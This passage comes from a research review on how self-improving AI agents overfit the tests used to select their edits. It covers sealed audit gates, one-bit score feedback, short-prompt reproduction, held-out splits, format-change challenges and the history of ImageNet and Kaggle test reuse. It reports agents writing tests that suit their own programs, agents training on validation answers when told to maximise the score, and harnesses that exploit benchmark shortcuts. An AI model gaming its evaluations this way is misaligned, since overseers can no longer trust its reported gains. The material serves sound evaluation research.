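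Restoring the old version works only if the system has kept a copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) tested this with a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its old behaviour, within the normal variation between runs. When the system had to write a new edit to undo the change, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than for an agent that had never changed. SEAL saves the program and its tests together, which also stops the agent from keeping new tests that fit a rejected program.

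### The limit on the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit for any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless candidate, so that it accepts one with probability 1 − α, and let β be the chance that it accepts a harmful one.

Acceptance depends only on the visible evidence. The difference between these two probabilities, 1 − α − β, therefore can't be larger than the greatest difference that any pattern in that evidence can show. Statisticians call this greatest difference the total variation distance, or TV. Rearranging gives

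α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose no pattern in the test results and transcripts differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points between harmless and harmful candidates. Then the share of harmless candidates a gate rejects and the share of harmful ones it accepts must add up to at least 90%. A gate that rejects only 5% of harmless candidates must therefore accept at least 85% of harmful ones. More careful analysis of the same evidence can't bring the total below 90%.

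The formula does not show how informative the agent's evidence is. In the comparison with equal proposals, the agents' own tests were informative enough to prevent most of the losses. Guo and colleagues say their result doesn't show that such evidence is worthless in general or that SEAL is the smallest possible remedy.

The same limit applies to an external audit. It helps only if its results differ more between harmful and harmless candidates than the agent's evidence does, and being outside the agent's control doesn't ensure this. Wang and Qi found a bad external check on their own company's platform, where a language model scored how varied and balanced sets of training data were. In 9 of 37 configurations, the model gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance and reported no error. A developer can catch this failure by removing the property the model is supposed to measure and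 checking whether the score changes.

### When the audit is wrong

A sealed audit can also rank two programs in the wrong order. In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted two early programs and rejected the next 19 candidates. The second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL followed its rule correctly but still promoted the worse program. A larger audit would make such errors rarer only if they are due to chance.

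The higher audit score then made that program hard to replace. SEAL would have rejected even a return to the better program unless the slack was at least 1.5 points. The 19 later candidates scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit, so most of them were probably poor, and the gate may still have prevented further losses.

SEAL also did well in three other games. Over 12 combinations of model and game, it did better than having no gate in nine, tied in two and did worse in one. Some wins were small. GPT-5.5's average on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 779 to 801, but its runs varied by hundreds of points. DeepSeek's rose from 204 to 1,092, well beyond the variation between runs. Both ties were in Pong, where two models lost every point with or without SEAL because they never found a good program for the gate to preserve.

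### Research agents with one-bit feedback

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave agents a test that they could neither write nor read. Claude Opus agents running in Claude Code developed machine-learning models for eight datasets. Each agent edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it for evaluation on a hidden validation set, which served as the selection set. The agent kept the change if the model beat the best one so far and otherwise went back to the previous version. The agents never saw the separate final test set.

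The agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them by the metric. The system enforced the separation by keeping the validation data out of the agents' workspace.

In the first condition, agents saw the exact validation score of each model. They worked for up to several hundred rounds, and their validation scores stayed close to their final test scores on all eight datasets.

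In the second condition, agents learned only whether each model beat the best so far. This is a simpler form of the Ladder, with no published score and no minimum size for an improvement. On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the final test performance of agents with full scores. Bertran and colleagues ran each condition three times per dataset.

Their explanation is that the agents mostly choose among quite different approaches, so the better one is usually clear without an exact score. The agents also had all the training data and could set part of it aside for more detailed measurements. One-bit feedback might hurt performance more in a task where the hidden test is the only useful source of information.

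One-bit feedback also makes it possible to limit the overfitting mathematically. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is no earlier model to beat. By the time of the j-th improvement, the other j − 1 can have occurred in at most C(49, j−1) different sets of rounds. By the counting argument from the mathematics of holdouts, the true accuracy is within

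ε_j = √(ln(2·C(49, j−1) / δ_j) / (2n))

of the measured accuracy. Here n is the number of validation items, and δ_j is one seventh of the total 5% error rate, so the bounds hold for all seven improvements at once.

With 5,000 validation items, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 200 tasks, a more typical size for an agent benchmark, the same formula gives 11.9 and 23.5 points. A sharper version of the bound helps when accuracy is close to 100%. For one image classifier with about 94% accuracy, it reduces the final bound from 4.7 to 2.5 points. On the five classification datasets, validation and final test accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

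### Reproducing a result from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also asked why the agents with full scores overfit so little. They suspected that successful machine-learning methods usually have short descriptions. By the description-length argument, a model that follows from a short description can't closely fit individual validation items.

They tested this by compressing each improvement into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). One agent reads the full record of the search and writes the prompt. A fresh agent then gets only this prompt, the training data and some starter code, and tries to train an equally good model. It can't see the original agent's code or any validation results.

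The prompts are dense but readable to an expert. In one, "12L d768" stands for a neural network with 12 layers and a width of 768. The original agent had made about 30 non-standard choices in designing that language model. Fresh agents matched its performance from descriptions of only 16 tokens, but did much worse with eight tokens, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

A reproduction counted as successful if the original agent's validation result was no more than 5% better in relative terms.

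| Dataset | Task | Validation items | Improvements reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene-Expr | Classifying artificial gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying small images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Training an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
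| ImageNet | Classifying images into 1,000 classes | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| HH-RLHF | Predicting which answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Training a language model | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

In total, fresh agents reproduced 38 of 41 improvements, and the total was the same with 64-token prompts. But the 5% criterion is loose for some tasks. On SST-2, agents with no description reached about 91% accuracy and the one-bit search ended at about 94%, so an agent with an empty prompt would have passed. It would also have passed on the census data, where the figures were about 79% and 82%. The gene data are better evidence, because agents without a description got only 62%, compared with about 75% at the end of the one-bit search.

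The mathematical guarantee for a 32-token prompt is also weak. With 100,000 possible tokens and 5,000 validation items, counting all possible prompts gives a bound of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues recognise that this is too loose to be useful and treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model, so a successful reproduction is evidence that the original model is sound but doesn't prove it.

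### Deliberate overfitting

If short prompts leave out information about individual validation items, they should not reproduce gains that depend on those items. Bertran and colleagues tested this by encouraging agents to overfit. They told the agents that their only goal was to maximise the validation score, and gave them all the validation data, including the correct answers. For five of the eight datasets, they also used smaller validation sets, and for two of those they added incorrect labels. CIFAR-10, for instance, had only 200 validation images, and 10% of the labels were wrong.

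Agents on every task learned to train on the validation data. Some added it to the training set, and others finished by training only on validation items. Bertran and colleagues counted 38 of 102 improvements as overfitting because the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the final test result.

Fresh agents then tried to reproduce all 102 improvements from prompts of up to 128 tokens. They failed on all 38 overfitted ones and on six of the other 64. As a test for overfitting, failure to reproduce therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

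This kind of overfitting was fairly easy to detect. The fresh agents had no validation data and were instructed to ignore any part of the prompt that mentioned it, so they could not repeat a method that trained on that data.

A short prompt can still carry a lucky choice to a fresh agent. If an agent tries 1,000 random seeds and keeps the one with the best validation score, the prompt can include that seed in a few tokens, and the fresh agent may get nearly the same inflated score. With 5,000 validation items, such luck would add only a point or two, which is below the 10% threshold for overfitting but could be enough to pass a gate that promotes small improvements. The reproduction test is better suited to finding large false gains.

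### Who writes the test and who can read it

Hiding the scores did little harm in either study. It may have helped with SEAL, and it made almost no difference with Bertran and colleagues' research agents. Without hidden scores, however, Guo and colleagues' unprotected agents often failed badly, while the research agents that saw full scores hardly overfit.

One likely reason is that the research agents were tested on thousands of fixed items, whereas an agent that writes its own tests can choose cases its program already handles. But the research agents also went back to the previous version whenever a change didn't help, and Guo and colleagues' unprotected agents did not. In the comparison with equal proposals, going back alone prevented most of the losses. The tasks also differed. Good methods for classifying images are widely known, while an agent writing an Atari program has to work out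 much more for itself.

A third study comes closer to isolating the effect of the test. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same research agent on 30 past Kaggle competitions with two kinds of evaluation. In one, the agent split the data itself and reported its own scores. In the other, the system fixed the split, hid the labels and did the scoring, but still told the agent each score. The table gives the average leaderboard position as a percentile, where 100 is first place.

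| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By the system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Agents that scored themselves stopped improving after a day, while the others kept improving. Agents saw scores in both conditions, so hiding scores can't explain the difference.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also doubt that the self-scoring agents had memorised their validation data. When the system did the scoring, it used one part of the data to guide the search and another to choose the final model. Choosing the model on the first part instead gave nearly the same results, although the search had used that part throughout. They blame self-scoring's poor results on unreliable evaluation, because an agent could get a lucky split or make a mistake in its scoring code. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores and stopped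 all progress. They think real overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

However, the system's evaluation fixed the split, replaced the agent's scoring code and hid the labels all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of being able to read its answers.

The best evidence about letting agents read the data comes from Bertran and colleagues' experiment on deliberate overfitting, which has a similar weakness. Every agent with access to the answers was also told to maximise the validation score, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would misuse the answers unprompted.

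Letting an agent write its own tests need not be harmful if it can also see the real score. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, the blog post that inspired Guo and colleagues' experiment, Weng (2026) describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write a program that plays Breakout. Codex wrote its own regression tests, but it could also run complete games, read their scores and study recordings of failures. The program's score rose from 99 to 387, 507, 839 and finally 864, the maximum.

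Guo and colleagues' highest average was 35. The scores are not directly comparable, because the two projects used different models and limits, and Guo and colleagues changed how the game behaved in their final evaluation. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a lack of real feedback hurt their agents, as well as bad tests. Weng also warns that a program can learn to exploit a test that is too narrow.

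Agents can even help improve the evaluator, as long as a fixed standard decides whether the new evaluator is better. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) develops a coding agent and a code reviewer together. The reviewer stays fixed for a period while it grades the coding agent's work. A new reviewer can then replace it, based mainly on how well it judges a held-out set of code changes known to be good or bad. After a replacement, the system discards all scores that depended on the old reviewer.

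The best coding agent from this search solved 82.1% of held-out software tasks on a benchmark called DeepSWE, compared with 75.0% for a search that used only fixed tests. The difference was smaller on another benchmark, Polyglot, at 71.7% and 69.9%. Both searches still ran the benchmark's own tests, so the reviewer supplemented these external tests rather than replacing them. Each decision to replace the reviewer also reuses the same labelled code changes, so the reviewers could begin to overfit them over a long search.

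## Experiments on whether selected procedures work on new tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether a harness found by search works on new tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, and split it into a development set of 45 tasks, a selection set of 10 and a final test set of 34.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each searched for a better harness for their own use, starting from one whose only tool was a command line. They used AHE, a search method in which a second agent reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompts, tools and control code. In a separate experiment, the search and the final scoring both used all 89 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

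| Model | All 89 tasks, before | All 89 tasks, after | 34 test tasks, before | 34 test tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 53.0 |

The average gain was 2.1 points when the search and the scoring used the same tasks, and zero on the test tasks. The 34 test tasks are too few to show that the method overfits severely, as Wang and colleagues conclude. Each harness made two attempts at each task, so one attempt is worth 1.5 points, and none of the three changes in score is larger than that. If the old and new harnesses get different results in 20% of attempts, the standard error of each change is about 5.4 points, and a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. By the same calculation, the gains on all 89 tasks could also be due to chance. The search may have found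 little that helped on any tasks.

Plain repeated sampling is a more informative comparison. Given five attempts per task and unit tests to identify a success, the unchanged starting harness solved 82.0% of the 89 tasks, averaged over the three models. Five attempts with AHE solved 79.0%. Agents that kept the starting harness but revised their previous attempt solved 87.1%. A rise from 68% with a single attempt to 79% with five can therefore look like the result of a better harness when it comes from having more attempts. Without unit tests, agents that chose the best of their own five attempts scored 72.3%, compared with 68.2% for a single attempt and 67.4% for AHE. However, repeated sampling needs five attempts at every new task, whereas a better harness would keep helping after the search ended.

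Wang and colleagues had more success with games, where the agent could revise its harness for one game at a time. On 25 games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, these revisions raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. Each harness had to work only on the game it was revised for, so the gain is evidence of adaptation, not transfer.

### A larger held-out set

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report clearer transfer in *Harness Compass*. They ran the search on 50 bugs drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from Python projects, and kept the other 450 as a final test set. They used GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning for every role.

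Their method adds three things to a loop like AHE's. First, the proposer's instructions forbid edits that name a task, a test or a function from the code under repair, and tell the proposer to consider whether each edit would help with a library it has never seen. Jiang and colleagues' check for copied questions in HarnessEvolve has a similar aim. Second, the agent reports which parts of the harness got in its way, and the method keeps only complaints that the record of the attempt supports. Third, the method develops changes to code and changes to instructions separately, then merges the useful ones.

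| Version | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Content rule only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Content rule and agent feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| All three additions | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained 9.0 points on the search tasks and 3.1 on the held-out tasks, an optimism gap of 5.9 points. The full method gained 12.0 points on the search tasks and 8.8 on the held-out tasks, a gap of 3.2. With one attempt per task and results that differ on 20% of tasks, the standard error of a change on the held-out set is about 2 points. The full method's held-out gain is much larger than this error, but AHE's is less certain.

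Adding the agent's feedback raised the search score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6. A gate that used only the search tasks would have selected the version that did worse on the held-out tasks. This is consistent with overfitting, but the gain on the search set comes to two tasks, and the drop on the held-out set is only slightly larger than its standard error.

The random split also left the two sets closely related. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 231 of the 500 bugs, so a random draw of 50 search tasks would include about 23 from it on average. The held-out tasks are therefore new bugs in mostly familiar projects. Testing transfer to unfamiliar code would require keeping whole projects out of the search. Zhang and colleagues did test transfer to another model. Without further changes, the final harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the same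 450 tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%.

### Searching on several benchmarks at once

Another approach is to search over tasks so different that a trick for one kind is unlikely to help overall. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) mixed five benchmarks in every batch: Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), OfficeQA Pro (questions about financial documents), GAIA2 (personal-assistant tasks) and τ³-Bench banking (customer service). The same model solved the tasks and rewrote its own harness, which began as a 49-line program. Each of the five rounds used 12 previously unused tasks from each benchmark.

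A new version replaced the incumbent if it passed a few technical checks, such as completing a run without crashing. These checks did not use scores, so the winner's curse could not inflate the results, but nothing would stop a harmful edit that ran correctly. The table gives average success rates on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Start | After five rounds | Change in points (95% interval) |
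|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained most on Terminal-Bench, where it rose from 66.7% to 84.7% on the 29 held-out tasks. GLM-5.3 gained 12.7 points there. Wang and colleagues found no gain on the same benchmark, though they used other models and another search method. The starting harness may also explain part of the difference, because a search has less to gain if it starts from a harness with fewer faults. Xu's starting harness didn't limit how long a command could run or how much text it could return, and a task failed if the output was too long for the model. All four models corrected both faults within two rounds.

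Xu then tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks not used in the search. The average gain was 12.5 points, with an interval of 8.6 to 16.3, but most of it came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, which rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness had failed on 65 of those tasks because searches returned too much text. The new one shortened long outputs and answered 57 of them correctly. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the improvement carried over to new tasks only where the old fault occurred.

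GPT-5.6 Luna's loss shows the risk of having no gate. In the first round, Luna wrote code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long. The deleted text could include the user's requests, so the agent kept looking around until it ran out of time. Luna misread this as useless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the text it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A floor on average performance would probably have stopped a decline this large.

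GPT-5.6 Sol also lost an ability when Xu continued the search for two more rounds on a sixth benchmark, Claw-Eval. Each round included 20 old tasks that the model had already solved, four from each original benchmark. The model's GAIA2 score still fell from 47% to 38%, because the last edit added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 tasks impossible. None of the 20 old tasks in that round came from that category. A failure on one of them would not have blocked the edit either, because they served only as information for the proposer.

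### Repairs that do not carry over

Many proposers work mainly from failures, as Hu and Tang's did. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested how much an agent can improve by learning only from failures. For each model, they collected tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent then worked through these tasks and learned only from further failures, without seeing its scores or the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues tried three methods, which stored lessons in a memory, a skill document or the harness. The tasks included household chores in a text-based world, customer service and online shopping.

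After an update, the agents solved some of the tasks they had just failed, but their success rates on held-out tasks rose little and sometimes fell. A longer run of 800 household tasks showed the same pattern. Some of the successes on previously failed tasks were probably luck. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing it four times in a row, and even if it learned nothing from those failures, it would still have a 20% chance of solving the task on the next attempt.

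Zhao and colleagues read samples of the updates and found that Qwen3.5-27B attributed its failure to a wrong or unsupported cause in 31 to 53% of them, depending on the task and method. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25 to 39%. The agents also dropped the conditions from some lessons. For example, one agent turned the advice to go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page.

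Keeping only correct lessons did little to improve transfer to new tasks. In five combinations of model, method and task, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified by hand. This modestly improved the repair of old tasks in all five, but in four the agent did no better on held-out tasks than with no lessons. The lessons were true but tied to particular steps of the original task. A reviewer who checks only whether an edit is correct would let many useless edits through, so the gate still needs held-out tasks.

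Learning from successful attempts improved agents' performance on held-out tasks more than being told their scores or investigating failures further. However, the successful attempts came from tasks that the model had already solved three times out of three, so the easier tasks may explain part of the difference. The skill-document method varied less on held-out tasks than the other two methods but gained little. Its validation gate can only reject bad lessons, so any gain depends on the proposer supplying good ones.

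*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) reports a case in which an agent's skills improved on the tasks used to select them but did worse on new tasks. The agent shops in a simulated store and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A language model proposes small edits to the agent's skills, and a gate accepts an edit if it raises the average reward on 20 selection tasks. Over six runs, the average gain of the accepted edits on the selection tasks was 0.0064. On 60 new tasks, the reward of the final skill collections was 0.0486 lower.

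This is weak evidence. The gate accepts only changes that score higher on its own tasks, so the first figure had to be positive whether or not the changes helped. Wang argues that noise could not produce both a gain and a loss this large. But average rewards in these experiments were often around 0.2, where the standard error of an average over 60 tasks can be as large as 0.05, about the size of the loss. Averaging over six runs would reduce this error only if the runs' errors were independent. All the runs also used the same model and the same kind of task.

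The gate was faulty at first. It compared a candidate's score on the selection tasks with the incumbent's score on the training tasks. In one run, this set the threshold at 0.257, although the incumbent had scored only 0.100 on the selection tasks. Wang corrected the gate and repeated many of the experiments. Accepted changes in six of the corrected runs gained about 0.042 on average, so the figure of 0.0064 may come from the faulty version.

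### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

Randomly splitting a benchmark's questions can't reveal a shortcut that works on both sides of the split. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a shortcut benchmark-wide. For example, a harness that always looks first where the benchmark usually keeps its evidence will also do well on held-out questions. The paper distinguishes this from a task-specific shortcut, such as recognising one question and opening the right document, which is useless for new questions.

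The main example is OfficeQA, which has 246 questions about 697 US Treasury documents. Many questions depend on units such as thousands or millions of dollars. When a document states a unit, a table begins on the next line of text 95.2% of the time. A harness could therefore learn to find units by looking just above a table. That rule would help with every question in the benchmark but could fail on reports with a different layout.

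To detect such a shortcut, Zhu and colleagues change the benchmark's format while keeping the questions, answers and scoring the same. The change may make the tasks harder or easier for any harness, so they compare gains over the starting harness H₀. If R is the score in the original format and R_b the score in the altered one, the gain that harness H loses is

Δ_b(H) = [R(H) − R(H₀)] − [R_b(H) − R_b(H₀)].

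Suppose a new harness scores 70% and the starting one 60% in the original format, and they score 58% and 55% in an altered format. The gain shrank from 10 points to 3, so 7 points of it depended on the original format. The new harness's score fell by 12 points, but 5 of those were lost because the altered format is harder for both harnesses.

The CHASE method adds a second agent, the Challenger, to the usual loop. After each new harness, the Challenger looks for a format change that removes as much of the harness's gain as possible. Programs check that the change leaves the tasks intact, and CHASE then measures the loss again on 24 fresh questions. If the loss is large enough, the altered format becomes a permanent regression test for gains. From then on, no harness may lose more than 5 points of its gain in that format.

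In the first round on OfficeQA, the proposer wrote a harness that included an instruction to keep an explicit unit for every number in a calculation. The Challenger's hypothesis was that this harness might rely on units being in their usual place. It proposed moving each table's notes and units above the table, and a program did this by changing how search results presented the retrieved text. With this change, the harness's gain over the starting harness fell from 8.2 points to −5.1 on the 49 questions used to develop it. CHASE rejected the harness and returned to the starting one. In the third round, it found a harness that gained 4.1 points and passed the test.

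A 13-point reversal on the same questions suggests that the gain depended on the format. Some of the reversal may be regression to the mean, because the search favours harnesses that score well on these 49 questions. The 24 fresh questions partly protect against this.

The final results are less clear. Zhu and colleagues tested the finished harnesses on 76 sealed questions and on 90 questions from OfficeQA Pro V2, which uses a separate set of documents. They ran their own versions of three rival methods, including Meta-Harness, which selects only for the original score. The altered-format scores below are calculated from their published averages.

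| Harness | Original format | Altered format | Separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 68.0% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| Meta-Harness | 63.6% | 64.5% | 29.3% |
| HarnessCompass | 64.0% | 62.3% | 26.3% |
| HarnessEvolve | 69.3% | 67.1% | 24.1% |
| CHASE | 68.9% | 68.0% | 30.4% |

Relative to the starting harness, all four evolved harnesses did at least as well in the altered format as in the original. HarnessEvolve's lead, for example, grew from 1.3 to 2.6 points. The results on the sealed questions therefore provide no evidence that the finished harnesses depended on this feature of the format. The ranking changed more on the separate documents. HarnessEvolve had the best score in the original format but the worst on the new documents, where it was 6.3 points behind CHASE. Zhu and colleagues' 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. HarnessCompass, which transferred well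 on SWE-bench Verified, scored below the starting harness in all three columns, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise with 76 or 90 questions.

Syn-Ledger provides better evidence. It is a set of artificial accounting tasks with known shortcuts that Zhu and colleagues built in and could later remove. On 208 held-out tasks with the shortcuts in place, HarnessEvolve raised accuracy by 11.7 points, from 81.9% to 93.6%. With the shortcuts removed, the starting harness scored 15.2% and HarnessEvolve 18.3%, a gain of 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the reduction in the gain is 2.4 to 14.9 points. An ordinary holdout would have contained the same shortcuts, so the whole 11.7-point gain would have passed. CHASE gained 5.3 points with the shortcuts in place, less than HarnessEvolve, but 23.1 points without them.

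These tasks were designed to contain strong shortcuts, so the size of the effect may not be typical. On 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Zhu and colleagues changed the layout of bug reports and the order of fields in tool outputs. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points, and CHASE's fell from 11.4 to 10.5. With five attempts per task, HarnessEvolve's 4.8-point drop equals five of 105 attempts.

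Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a harness's gain can depend on shortcuts. The limit applies only if the recorded changes, applied one after another, would remove every shortcut, which nobody can check on a real benchmark. It is also very loose, because the allowance for sampling error alone is 73 points with 76 questions, one altered format and 97.5% confidence.

### Choosing a test for each kind of overfitting

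These experiments and the earlier ones suggest the following division of work between the tests.

| Cause of a false gain | Random split | Altered format | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky scores on the selection tasks | Detects it | Detects part of it | Detects it |
| Fixes for particular tasks | Detects them, unless near-copies are on both sides | Usually misses them | Detects them |
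| Facts about one project or set of documents | Misses them, unless whole projects are held out | Usually misses them | Detects them |
| Reliance on the benchmark's format | Misses it | Detects it, if the change affects the right feature | Detects it, if the format differs |
| An error in the checker | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if the checker differs |

A large random split is enough to reveal overfitting from reused selection tasks. For example, when TRUST did not correct for reuse, more promotions brought no improvement on Gao and colleagues' separate test tasks. But a split of 34 tasks is too small to detect most effects of a few points.

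Testing on a second benchmark can detect the most reasons a gain might not carry over, but the results are harder to interpret. If the gain disappears, it may have depended on a shortcut, or the new tasks may not need the improvement, as on four of Xu's five additional benchmarks. Changing the format of the original test makes the cause easier to identify because the questions stay the same, but it tests only the features that someone thought to change.

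Relying on a format can be useful if an agent will only ever read documents in that format, such as Treasury documents with units above the tables. The developer has to decide which conditions could change in use and vary those in testing, as Guo and colleagues did when they altered the behaviour of the Atari games in their final evaluation.

Like any other holdout, an altered format or a second benchmark is no longer an independent test once it influences selection. CHASE had to keep its gain in the altered SWE-Bench Pro format to be selected, so its good result in that format, even on new tasks, doesn't show how well it would work if the format were changed in a different way. To measure that, the developer needs a format that the search has never used.

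## The record of benchmarks reused for years

Machine-learning researchers reused test sets long before agents began to rewrite their own procedures. For almost a decade, they compared image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and often tuned their models to raise those scores. In the worst case, this much adaptive reuse could have made the scores meaningless.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to check whether models had overfitted to the old ones through years of reuse. They drew unused images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model scored lower on the new images, by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

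| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best neural network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best neural network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

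But the models ranked in almost the same order on the new images. A lead of one point on the original images became about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If years of tuning had mainly fitted models to the original images, the later models' leads over the earlier ones would have shrunk.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They asked paid workers to pick out the images that belonged to a given class, then built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often workers had picked their images. In the set where workers picked the images 73% of the time on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels, so small choices in building a test can move scores by 14 points. How often workers picked an image doesn't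 fully explain the drop, however, because they picked the original images about as often (71%) as those in the hardest new set. The experiment also can't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Roelofs and colleagues avoided the problem of harder images by studying Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part, without telling contestants which items are in which. During the competition, contestants see only their scores on the public part, which works like a selection set. Scores on the private part, the final test set, decide the winner. Since both parts usually come from the same source, a large gap between the two scores suggests overfitting.

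"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting to the public test data. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. One speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions for 3,171 public test items. With that many submissions, a majority-vote attack could have recovered nearly all the public labels if they had been yes-or-no answers. Yet the top tenth of submissions scored slightly better on the private test data than on the public data.

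Other competitions showed signs of mild overfitting. In one on predicting insurance purchases, the top submissions' public scores were about a point too high. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, when teams had had the least chance to adapt to the public scores.

Five competitions had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues treat them as outliers. One had a public and a private part that differed systematically. Another had only 90 public items, two had private parts of 100 and 209 items, and the last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The gaps shrank among the very best submissions, which suggests they came from noise rather than adaptive reuse. Still, these small tests most resemble agent benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend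 at least 10,000 test items.

Deliberate tuning to the public score can do more damage. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private data. It said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

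*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also warns that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Some of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps, so they are evidence that serious overfitting can happen, but the broader survey by Roelofs and colleagues is better evidence of how common it is.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One reason is the size of the tests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates that researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and be 95% confident that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. That figure assumes they choose all the models before testing any.

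The models also tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas they would have matched on 62% if their errors had been independent. This agreement makes chance differences between two equally good models about 37% smaller, by the formula for paired tests, and Mania and colleagues estimate that it lets researchers test about four times as many models with the same confidence. Twenty models from an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images, so the effect isn't limited to hand-designed models.

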